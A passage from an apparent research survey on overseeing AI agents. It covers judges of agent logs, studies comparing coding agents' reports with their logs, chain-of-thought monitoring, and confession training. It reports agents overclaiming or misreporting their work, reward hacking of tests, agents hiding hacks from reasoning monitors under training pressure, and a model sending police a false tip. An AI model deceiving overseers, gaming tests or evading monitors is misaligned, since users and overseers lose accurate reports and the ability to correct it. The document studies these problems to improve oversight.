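*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of bad runs the judge flags and the share of good runs it approves. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the records of good and bad runs differ. It is 0 if good and bad runs produce each record equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record. At TV = 0, no judge can achieve a balanced accuracy above 50%. This limit applies to Mohammadi's reply-only judge on faults that leave the reply unchanged.

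Xu tested nine models as judges of an assistant that serves several customers and may reveal one customer's data to another. A reply that gives a customer someone else's address may look normal, but one that gives a blood type, "O+", as a delivery address is clearly wrong. Even when every leak was of this obvious kind, the models averaged only 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%. In a follow-up, telling the models to check whether the value was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, but the same instruction left them at chance when the leaked value looked normal.

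An instruction can therefore make a judge notice evidence it has overlooked, but a judge that lacks the evidence has to be given it. Models scored 50.4% when Xu asked them to imagine how the assistant would have replied if the other customer's data had been different. They scored 90.0% when they received the reply from an actual second run, along with a rule for comparing the two replies.

A restricted view may also let a judge answer one question but not another. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) gave five frontier models records of simulated workflows in which an early step had sometimes selected the wrong item. Three reduced views, two of them based on common logging standards, kept the sign of failure at the end but left out the decision that caused it. With these views, the models still recognized failed runs almost perfectly, but none identified the step where the fault began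 in more than 0.5% of cases. With the full record, they identified it in 34% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

A judge may name a cause even when its evidence is insufficient. Zhu and Pu also built pairs of runs that looked identical but had different causes, and told the models to say so if they couldn't determine the cause from the record. When these ambiguous records contained plenty of other detail, Claude Opus 5 named a single cause 12.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 did so 87.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time. Asking the models to rule out other explanations first lowered the rate to zero for Claude Opus 5 and 39% for GPT-5.5, but did not change it for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max.

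*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a similar failure. An agent stated that nobody had created a certain page on a company's internal wiki. The page existed, and the log showed that the agent had never opened it. Shown only the question and the agent's answer, Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Kimi-K2.6 also credited the agent with a thorough search. This single case doesn't show how often such judges are fooled, but neither model could have checked the search from what it was given.

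### When the evidence is there but hard to find

Mohammadi's complete runs had about six steps, whereas a coding agent's record can be as long as a book. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can find the decisions in such records that a user would want to verify. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 software tasks.

In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several requirements from a task's documentation but left the code that implements them. The judge has to find important behavior that the remaining documentation doesn't specify. In SilentSwap, they left the documentation alone and changed five behaviors in the code without making the existing tests fail. The judge has to find the changes. FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. The judge sees the session up to the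 objection and has to identify the decision that prompted it.

Sun and colleagues also tested organizing the evidence into what they call an *Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph*, which a program builds without using a language model. For a session, the program puts each user request together with the agent's actions and responses, groups these by task, and records links between tasks. For code, it groups each result with the conditions and operations that produce it and links related functions. Everything in the graph keeps a reference to its source, so the judge can read the original evidence.

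The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3:

| Test set and measure | Range without graph | Average without graph | Average with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: missing requirements identified | 0.12–0.49 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SilentSwap: changed code located | 0.26–0.56 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| FeedbackTrace: decision identified | 0.26–0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

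The graph improved nearly every model's score, but the average judge still missed much of what it was looking for. The gain on FeedbackTrace must come from better use of the evidence, because judges without the graph already received the whole session. In the two code tests, judges had to search for files and choose which to read. The graph also helped them choose, so some of the gain there may come from better access to the evidence.

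Missing evidence explains few of the failures that remained. Sun and colleagues checked whether three models that used the graph had received the evidence they needed. In FeedbackTrace, each model failed 55 to 59 times by one grader's scores, and the evidence was in view every time. In the code tests, it was in view in 69% to 81% of the failures they analyzed.

Without the graph, the same three models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of FeedbackTrace sessions in the shortest third by length, and in 42% of those in the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third to 53%. Long sessions may differ from short ones in other ways, so length may not account for the whole decline.

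A separate test included records that did not need the user's attention. Without the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the FeedbackTrace sessions that needed attention and 88% of those that did not. Its high recall was nearly as uninformative as that of Mohammadi's reply-only judge, although it could see the whole session. GLM-5.3 flagged 46% of the sessions that needed attention and 36% of those that did not without the graph, compared with 54% and 16% with it. A judge that barely distinguishes good runs from bad ones may therefore lack access to the evidence or overlook it, and its verdicts alone don't show which.

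Sun and colleagues also built the graph into a review tool for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, Codex had to confirm that a program could reach an outside service. All four checks passed, but only because the program reused a stored response instead of contacting the service. Codex reported success without the tool, but when it had the tool, it looked up where the response came from and told the user that the connection remained untested. Codex ran each task only once with the tool and once without. The tool also prompted Codex to carry out specific reviews, so the prompts may have mattered as much as the graph.

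### Faults that nobody planted

Injected faults allow exact measurement, but they can differ from the mistakes agents make on their own. Mohammadi's script kept the correct refund amount in the reply even when the agent had refunded a different amount. When Qwen2.5-14B ran the desk itself, it stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. Some faults may therefore be visible in real replies but not in the injected versions.

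Qwen2.5-14B handled 60 cases in that trial, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13, all because the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these 13 runs and 18 of the other 47. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. In the seven faulty runs it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded like a resolution, a kind of early stop that the injected faults did not include. These runs have no clean parent runs for comparison, and the checker cannot detect invented promises or unnecessary lookups. Still, the step-checking judge's near-perfect score on injected early stops clearly did not carry over to this trial.

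Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 natural failures from three agent systems and had experts mark the decisive step in each. With the full record and the correct answer to the task, a model-based method found that step 30% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and information about the system's setup, it found the step 17% of the time. Access mattered for natural failures too, but the method still missed most of the decisive steps with the full record. Some of those errors may reflect uncertainty about which step was decisive, because the experts did not always agree at first.

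The size of these effects will depend on the judge. Mohammadi's main results come from two small models, and Sun and colleagues ran all eight of theirs with reasoning turned off or set low. More capable judges that reason for longer may overlook less, but they would face the same limit when the evidence is missing. AgentMonBench also covers only software, where researchers can often use tests to establish what changed. Its real sessions, in FeedbackTrace, include only decisions that a user noticed and objected to.

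## Comparisons of agents' reports with their logs

In experiments, researchers can give a judge the full record of an agent's run, but users often read only the message the agent writes when it finishes. Unlike a camera view or a terminal window, this report contains what the agent chooses to include. Researchers can check the report against the log of the agent's tool calls, such as the commands it ran and the files it opened, which the surrounding software records automatically. Several studies from 2026 did this for coding agents.

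### How much a closing report leaves out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares coding agents' closing reports with their logs, using SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with agents on their own projects. A model split each report into claims, and either fixed rules or the model matched each claim to an action in the log. Across the 5,115 sessions that could be compared, the reports referred to an average of 9.4% of the agents' actions.

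This figure sounds worse than it is, because the median session had 59 actions, the median report made only four claims, and each claim could match at most one action. Four claims can cover no more than 7% of 59 actions, however candid the agent is. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log. It matters more whether reports omit things that readers need to know.

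In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent work on 37 issues from real Python projects in four stages: investigating the problem, fixing it, testing the fix and assessing the remaining risks. After each stage, a model extracted facts from the full record and wrote questions about them. The same model then tried to answer the questions from different parts of the record, and a separate judge graded its answers. The table shows the scores on 4,799 questions.

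| What the reader saw | Score |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

A copy of the agent scored 93.6% when asked the questions directly. The agents therefore had most of this information and could state it, but hadn't put it in their reports. In one case, an agent working on the web framework Django found a risk in its change. With certain custom user models, someone who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error instead of being logged out. The reader with the full record identified what would trigger the error, but the reader with only the reports did not.

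Some of the questions concerned details that a supervisor could safely ignore, so Xu and colleagues had two models select the questions relevant to a supervisor's decisions. On a sample of questions that both models marked as relevant, the reader scored 55.3% with the reports and 91.4% with the full record. The gap also remained for 30 issues where hidden tests confirmed the fix, with final scores of 57.1% and 91.9%.

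Two human annotators examined a sample of the facts that readers of the reports had failed to recover, and estimated that 55% to 59% of the gap came from events that the reports mentioned in too little detail. For example, one report mentioned a test using a fake database program but did not identify the two scripts involved or explain what each did. Reports rewritten from the full record to about the same total length scored eight points higher, so length was not the only obstacle. All the readers were models, though, so the scores don't show how much information a human supervisor would miss or whether missing it would change the supervisor's decisions.

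OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two other tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex substantially reduced these omissions, which suggests that the models could often recognize and report the obstacles but did not do so by default.

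### Reviews that stopped early

A short report can reasonably leave out details, but an agent that says it read a file it never opened has made a false claim. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tests for such claims. It defines *overclaiming* as reporting work that the agent's own record contradicts, regardless of the agent's intentions and of whether the finished work is correct.

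The researchers gave twelve models five review tasks, including auditing the security of a billing service and vetting 240 mathematical proofs. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks that involved code, leaving 1,140 runs. The files for each task fit within the context window of every proprietary model, so those agents had room to read everything.

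Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if a tool had shown the agent or one of its subagents at least one line unique to that file. Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's final message and any saved report with the list of unread files. The table shows what some of the models did when their reviews were incomplete.

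| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not disclose it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falls into either of the last two columns. By that measure, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. Rates for individual models ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and told the user that it had read all of them in full. GPT-5.6 Terra's statement in one review that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" was true, but the model had never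 opened 85 of them. In an honest report, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line and named a group of 113 unread ones as the main gap.

Smyth and colleagues had Opus 4.8 judge the report from each incomplete review eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time in 91% of cases. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report had explicitly claimed full coverage or merely failed to disclose the gap, a distinction that does not affect the 80.4% figure. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but Opus 4.8 did not have to work out which files the agent had read, because a program had already determined that from the log.

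The unread files sometimes contained serious problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the materials, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted their reviews were incomplete let their users know that more checking was needed, but they missed 77% of the defects, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were harder to find.

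Having agents delegate some of the reading reduced the number of misleading reports but did not make agents more candid about incomplete reviews. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, requiring subagents instead of forbidding them lowered the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% of runs to about 31%, because more agents finished the review.

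These rates come from long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

### False claims in everyday work

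*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-chat to study misreporting in ordinary use. The researchers collected cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected it. Two authors independently compared each claim with the record and classified 339 of them. Overstated success accounted for 69.3%. The rest included wrong descriptions of what the agent had done or seen, results credited to the wrong file or version, and unsupported technical explanations.

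In one case, the user wanted changes delivered to an existing *pull request*, a proposal to merge code into a project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result to an online repository and reported "Done." The user objected that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried pushing to another branch name, but the pull request did not change. It then discovered that it had been pushing to the project's main repository, while the pull request was linked to a contributor's separate copy. It pushed the changes there and confirmed that the pull request now contained them and could be merged. When the agent first reported "Done," it had merged the changes and passed the tests, but it had not delivered the work to the pull request as the user had asked.

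Passing tests is weak evidence that an agent's whole report is accurate, because the agent can finish most of a job, pass every test and still claim a result that the tests did not cover. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to correct the false claims that Yang and colleagues studied, although three or fewer were enough in half of the cases.

The 69.3% figure covers only problems that a user noticed and the agent acknowledged. Users are likely to notice that a supposedly finished feature doesn't work, but they may never question a wrong explanation of why a bug occurred. To estimate how common misreporting is, Yang and colleagues separately annotated 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports, or 37%. That count includes reports whose claims went beyond the evidence but might still have been true.

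*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found contradictions less often in more ambitious projects, in which coding agents built or improved other AI agents. Records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of the coding agents' 42 final reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 on improved ones. They contradicted no report that admitted partial failure. These rates are not directly comparable with the 80.4% found by Smyth and colleagues, who looked for undisclosed gaps as well as false claims and calculated that figure only from runs that were already incomplete.

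### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues also built a checker called FaithDetector. It uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the preceding record, guided by the kinds of misreporting they had found. They compared it with the same model given the same material and a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, the results were:

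| Measure | Simple request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found | 59.7% | 87.0% |
| Share of flagged claims that were unfaithful | 78.8% | 90.9% |

The improvement resembles the one Mohammadi got by telling a judge to check each step, although Yang and colleagues did not test which of FaithDetector's instructions caused it. FaithDetector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. It also flagged some reasonable inferences. In one session, an agent successfully ran an installation command that would normally create a certain file. The agent then claimed that the command had created the file, and FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had never confirmed that the file existed.

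A weaker checker can accept too many of an agent's claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 decide whether the log supported claims that their matching rules could not classify. In a sample of 99, it accepted 67% of the claims, while a human coder accepted 36%. One agent claimed that all tests had passed, but the human rejected this claim because the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate of how many claims lacked support. Training an agent on such a checker's verdicts could reward the unsupported claims that the training was meant to discourage, and Yang and colleagues warn that agents might learn to evade even a better checker.

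### A false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

Someone also has to check the log in time. In July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a message saying it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene. The page gave no description of a perpetrator. Anthropic had told Claude not to submit anything destructive but had not forbidden it to fill in forms.

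Claude sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police department said the tip had been flagged as spam and never reached investigators, and it called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, along with cases of Claude models exploiting software flaws on outside servers and getting around restrictions on paid data. The company turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

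This failure differed from a misleading closing report. Claude made its false statement to the police, and Anthropic had access to a complete log of what Claude had done all along. For 72 days, however, Anthropic knew no more about the incident than it would have with an incomplete log.

### Omission, error and deception

An agent that leaves an obstacle out of its report may or may not mislead the reader, and one that misreads a result and reports it wrongly has made an error. To deceive in the ordinary sense, an agent must know that it is creating a false impression and mean to do so. The comparisons with logs establish many omissions and false statements, but they provide little evidence about what the agents knew or intended when they wrote their reports.

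Some false claims look like plain errors. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent added four items to a list of six and reported that there were now fourteen. Smyth and colleagues describe a subtler kind, in which a model was given a single flawed proof to approve. In some runs, it restated the faulty step in its correct form, certified the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. The model may have been recalling the standard argument instead of checking the proof it was given, in which case it would not have known there was a flaw to conceal.

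Agents may also confuse what they planned to do with what they did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. Part of this pattern follows from their method. They reduced the plan, log and report to sequences of broad action types, such as reading or writing, and measured how well the report's sequence fit within each of the other two. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, any sequence found in the plan also occurs in the log, so the report can fit the plan better than the log only when the agent departs from the plan. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of confusion than it first appears, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not claim that it shows intent.

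Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read 240 proofs when it had opened one. This is harder to explain as a slip, because the agent's own context contained the evidence that the claim was false. But a model can have information in its context without using it when it writes a particular sentence. Finding out whether Sonnet 5 used the evidence would require looking at its reasoning or internal activity, or asking it separately, as in confession training.

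These studies do not measure deceptive inflation either. It requires no intent, but it does require overseers to overestimate the agents' work, and none of the studies recorded how overseers rated that work. A misleading report makes an overestimate likely, but a user who distrusts such reports and opens the files may not be misled.

### Did partial feedback teach agents to overclaim?

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded agents for appearing to finish. If graders scored confident reports above those that admitted gaps, and did not check the log, training would have favored overclaiming. They cite OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts. Yang and colleagues point to a similar case in which a model trained to simulate software environments learned to add assurances of success to its output.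 This raised its scores from a model judge without making its simulations more accurate.

The direction of the false claims also fits this explanation, but it fits others too. In the *AgentSWE* audit, all nine contradicted reports overstated what the agent had completed. Smyth and colleagues note that the tasks used in training may have been short enough that agents always did the work they reported. An agent could then have learned to announce completion rather than to report accurately, without fooling any grader, and nobody would have seen the difference until the tasks became longer. Agents may also have picked up the habit from their training text, since the summaries people write are usually of finished work.

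All of these studies examined finished models, and none varied the feedback used to train them. Comparing different models cannot settle whether partial feedback causes overclaiming, because the models also differ in their data, size, software and much else. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same long tasks. The first copy's overseer would see only the closing reports, while the second's would also check them against the logs. If partial feedback causes overclaiming, the first copy should overclaim more often when both leave the same amount of work unfinished. The booking experiment by Williams and colleagues showed that feedback from users who cannot see an error can teach a small model to lie about it, but not how much of the overclaiming in today's much larger agents comes from such feedback.

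OpenAI's attempt to correct o3's behavior offers some evidence about the cause but doesn't settle it. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, which reduced the false claims. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The effect of the new training may not have carried over from impossible tasks to tedious ones, or something other than the graders may have led the models to overclaim.

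## Tests of reading the agent's reasoning and asking it to report on itself

The log of Claude Sonnet 5's review shows that it opened one of 240 proofs, but not what it was thinking when it told the user it had read them all. An overseer can look for this in the agent's *written reasoning*, also called its chain of thought, which is the text a model produces before it acts or answers. An overseer can also ask the agent afterwards for a report separate from the one it wrote for the user. Both methods produce ordinary text, so they need no special tools, but they depend on the agent putting the relevant fact into words.

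### What a judge gains from the reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied an OpenAI reasoning model during its training on programming tasks. The model had learned two tricks that made the tests pass without solving the problem. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of the runs that used these tricks when it read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, but only 60% when it read the actions alone.

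The actions did contain evidence, since the tricks were in the code. But a line that ends a program early can have an innocent purpose, and the judge had to work out why this one was there. The reasoning often stated the plan outright, which no log of actions does. Much like Mohammadi's instruction to check each step, the reasoning also directed the judge to evidence it might have missed.

The agent had no incentive to keep its plan out of the reasoning, because its reward depended only on the tests. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from several competing AI companies, calls this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity". It is fragile partly because developers can destroy it by using it in training.

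### When training rewards the reasoning

Baker and colleagues penalized an agent when its reasoning contained a plan to cheat, by adding the judge's verdict on the reasoning to the agent's reward. A little of this pressure helped. With too much, the agent still cheated at a significant rate but stopped writing about it, so the judge could no longer use the reasoning to detect the cheating.

The theorem on deceptive inflation gives a reason to expect this. Once the judge's opinion of the reasoning affects the reward, the reasoning becomes another observation that the agent has an incentive to make look better. The agent can do this by giving up the plan or by leaving it out of the reasoning, and the judge can't tell which it did.

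Google has seen the same effect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the reward put pressure on the reasoning. The share of the agent's reward hacks that its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% relative to the start, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.

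If the number of signs of hacking is proportional to the number of hacks, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 89 of the first 100 would appear in the reasoning, compared with about 80 of the later 126. An overseer who counted only the hacks admitted in the reasoning would conclude that cheating had fallen by about a tenth, when it had risen by about a quarter.

In a comparable run, Google hid the agent's reasoning, and the agent mentioned its hacks about as often at the end of the run as at the start. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the change. This control also supports the simplest remedy, which is to leave the reasoning out of the reward and use it only for monitoring. Developers who do so give up a training signal, and they have to resist using it when the monitor keeps finding problems.

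Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards reasoning for having high *mutual information* with the model's own output, meaning that reading the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. No judge labels the reasoning as good or bad, so the reward does not penalize the agent for admitting a plan to cheat. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case because the model had been trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three.

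But reasoning can predict an output without explaining it. For example, the agent that speeds up a database query after reading a warning that the change loses records might write, "I will now change this setting." A reader could then predict the edit perfectly without learning about the warning. The results are encouraging for cases where the reasoning has drifted from the output, but they don't show that the method would reveal a consideration that the agent can leave unsaid.

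Developers can also train a model to record a specific piece of information in its reasoning. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained two small models to mark their best answer so far and update it whenever it changed. In one test, an agent crossed a grid with forbidden tiles while a simple program checked each proposed move against a set of rules. When the reasoning would have ended in an unsafe move, the program could usually substitute a safe one marked earlier, and the success rate rose from 46% to 96%. The program did well because the rules were easy to write down. Language models used as checkers instead struggled to identify the unsafe moves.

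### How researchers measure monitorability

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's *monitorability* as how well overseers can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out three kinds of tests for it.

In the first kind of test, researchers change something in the agent's situation, for instance by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the agent's answer, a judge should be able to tell that from the reasoning. In the second, the judge has to say how the agent solved a problem, and researchers use problems where they can establish the method independently. In the third, the judge has to say whether the finished work has some property, such as a deliberate flaw.

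They score a judge by multiplying two rates:

g-mean² = (share of positive cases flagged) × (share of negative cases cleared)

A judge that catches 90% of bad runs and clears 80% of good ones scores 0.72. A judge that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no good runs. The small Llama model in Mohammadi's test, which flagged nearly every run, would therefore score low. But flagging half of all runs at random scores 0.25, so a score somewhat above zero is not evidence that a judge can tell bad runs from good ones.

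Most of the leading models of 2025 were fairly but not perfectly monitorable by this measure. Judges did better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only the actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not materially reduce monitorability. Developers could gain some monitorability by using a smaller model that reasoned for longer, which could match a larger model's ability but used more computing power overall.

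Random variation complicates the first kind of test. When researchers add a hint, a model's answer may change by chance, leaving nothing in the reasoning for the judge to find. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, along with a new way to filter out cases dominated by this noise.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) graded reasoning directly in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had a model rate its *legibility*, whether a person can follow it, and its *coverage*, whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored high on difficult benchmarks. The method describes how models reason by default, and they recommend using it alongside tests against models that deliberately evade monitoring. Even reasoning with full coverage, enough to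 reproduce a piece of code, may omit a fact that should have stopped the agent from writing it.

### Hard problems solved without visible reasoning

Written reasoning is informative mainly because models need it. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and writing lets it store intermediate results and build on them. If a model can do more of its reasoning before it writes the next token, its overseer sees less of that reasoning.

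OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied what increases this ability. One cause was better prediction of text during a model's initial training, which developers measure as lower *perplexity*. Some changes to a model's architecture also increased it. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. This is a problem for overseers because lower perplexity is a basic goal of training that developers are unlikely to give up. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward, which Baker and colleagues' results support, does not address this problem.

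In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives the figures for mathematics. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best earlier model tested, the limit was problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

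These times measure how hard the problems are for people. A model may also have had far more practice at mathematics than at judging whether a database change is safe, so the times can't be assumed to apply to other tasks that a model does without writing out its reasoning. But a consideration that should stop an agent is often much simpler than a competition problem. For example, if a setting loses records under heavy load and the user's load is heavy, it takes one step to infer that the setting is unsafe for that user.

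If an agent can take that step silently, its reasoning might go directly from "the query is slow" to the edit. Every sentence would be true and relevant, but an overseer who read them all would know no more about the lost records than one who saw only the edited lines. If the reasoning would look the same whether or not the agent recognized the danger, Xu's limit applies to the reasoning too, and Christiano's condition for sound oversight fails again.

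OpenAI also measured *controllability*, how well a model can follow instructions about what to write in its reasoning. A highly controllable model could leave things out if it had a reason to. In March 2026, OpenAI found that controllability was surprisingly low across several leading models, which it considered good news. Larger models were somewhat more controllable, but further training and longer reasoning reduced controllability. By November, OpenAI was reporting that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase it. The findings may differ because the models and training methods differed, but the earlier one is no longer a safe basis for trusting what a model writes.

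Researchers can also miss a change of this kind. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model since, but nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark that measures such control did not yet exist.

凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning when explicitly told to, but had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models omit content in ordinary use. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

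OpenAI rightly calls silent ability and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its work, just as people write down sums they could do in their heads. But the trends in these proxies suggest that monitorability is declining. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of these foundations were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

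### Flaws that a model recognizes but doesn't state

If the reasoning leaves something out, an overseer can ask the model about it. But a model may have information that it can't report when asked, and OpenAI began measuring this difference well before written reasoning became common. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarize some aspect of a text, to judge whether a summary contained a flaw and to describe the flaw. In one example, a model summarized a story's setting as a medieval kingdom and was criticized for not mentioning that the kingdom is in a video game.

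People who had these criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the models were describing all the flaws they could detect. They had a model write two answers to each question and picked the better one in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticized each answer, a person judged whether the criticisms were valid and how serious they were, and the researchers kept the answer that these judgments favored. If a model could state every flaw it detected, the second way should have worked about as well as the first.

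The model's criticisms worked less well than its bare judgment on summaries and on a logic puzzle in which the model had to name a condition that an answer failed to satisfy. Larger models did not close the gap on summaries. The criticisms worked better than the bare judgment on addition and on a reading test. The gap depended on the task and showed no general trend toward closing.

One explanation is that the models had relevant knowledge but failed to articulate it, perhaps for lack of practice. They were trained to imitate criticisms that people wrote, and were not rewarded for mentioning everything they noticed. But a model can also recognize a bad answer without knowing what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might identify who wrote a summary from its style and guess that this person tends to make mistakes. That guess would improve the model's choices, but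 the model couldn't tell an overseer what the flaw was, because it hasn't found one. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that criticism doesn't help when a model can't put the problem into words, which is also why an honest debater can lose to obfuscated arguments.

### How confession training works

Unlike the models in that experiment, an agent whose reward depends on an overseer's opinion has a reason to hide a flaw. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., 2025) describes confession training, OpenAI's attempt to remove that incentive.

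The agent first does its task, and a grader scores the answer as usual. Another message then asks for a confession, in which the agent reports whether it complied with each instruction it should have followed and mentions anything it was unsure about. A grader scores the confession only for honesty. That score trains the confession and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so an agent that cheated on a test and confesses to it keeps its full reward for passing.

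This resolves part of Christiano's dilemma about rewarding the agent for information as well as for the work. If an honest report earns the same whether the work was good or bad, the agent gains nothing by doing bad work just to have something to disclose. But the method is not designed to improve the answer, so Christiano's plagiarist could still copy every essay and admit it.

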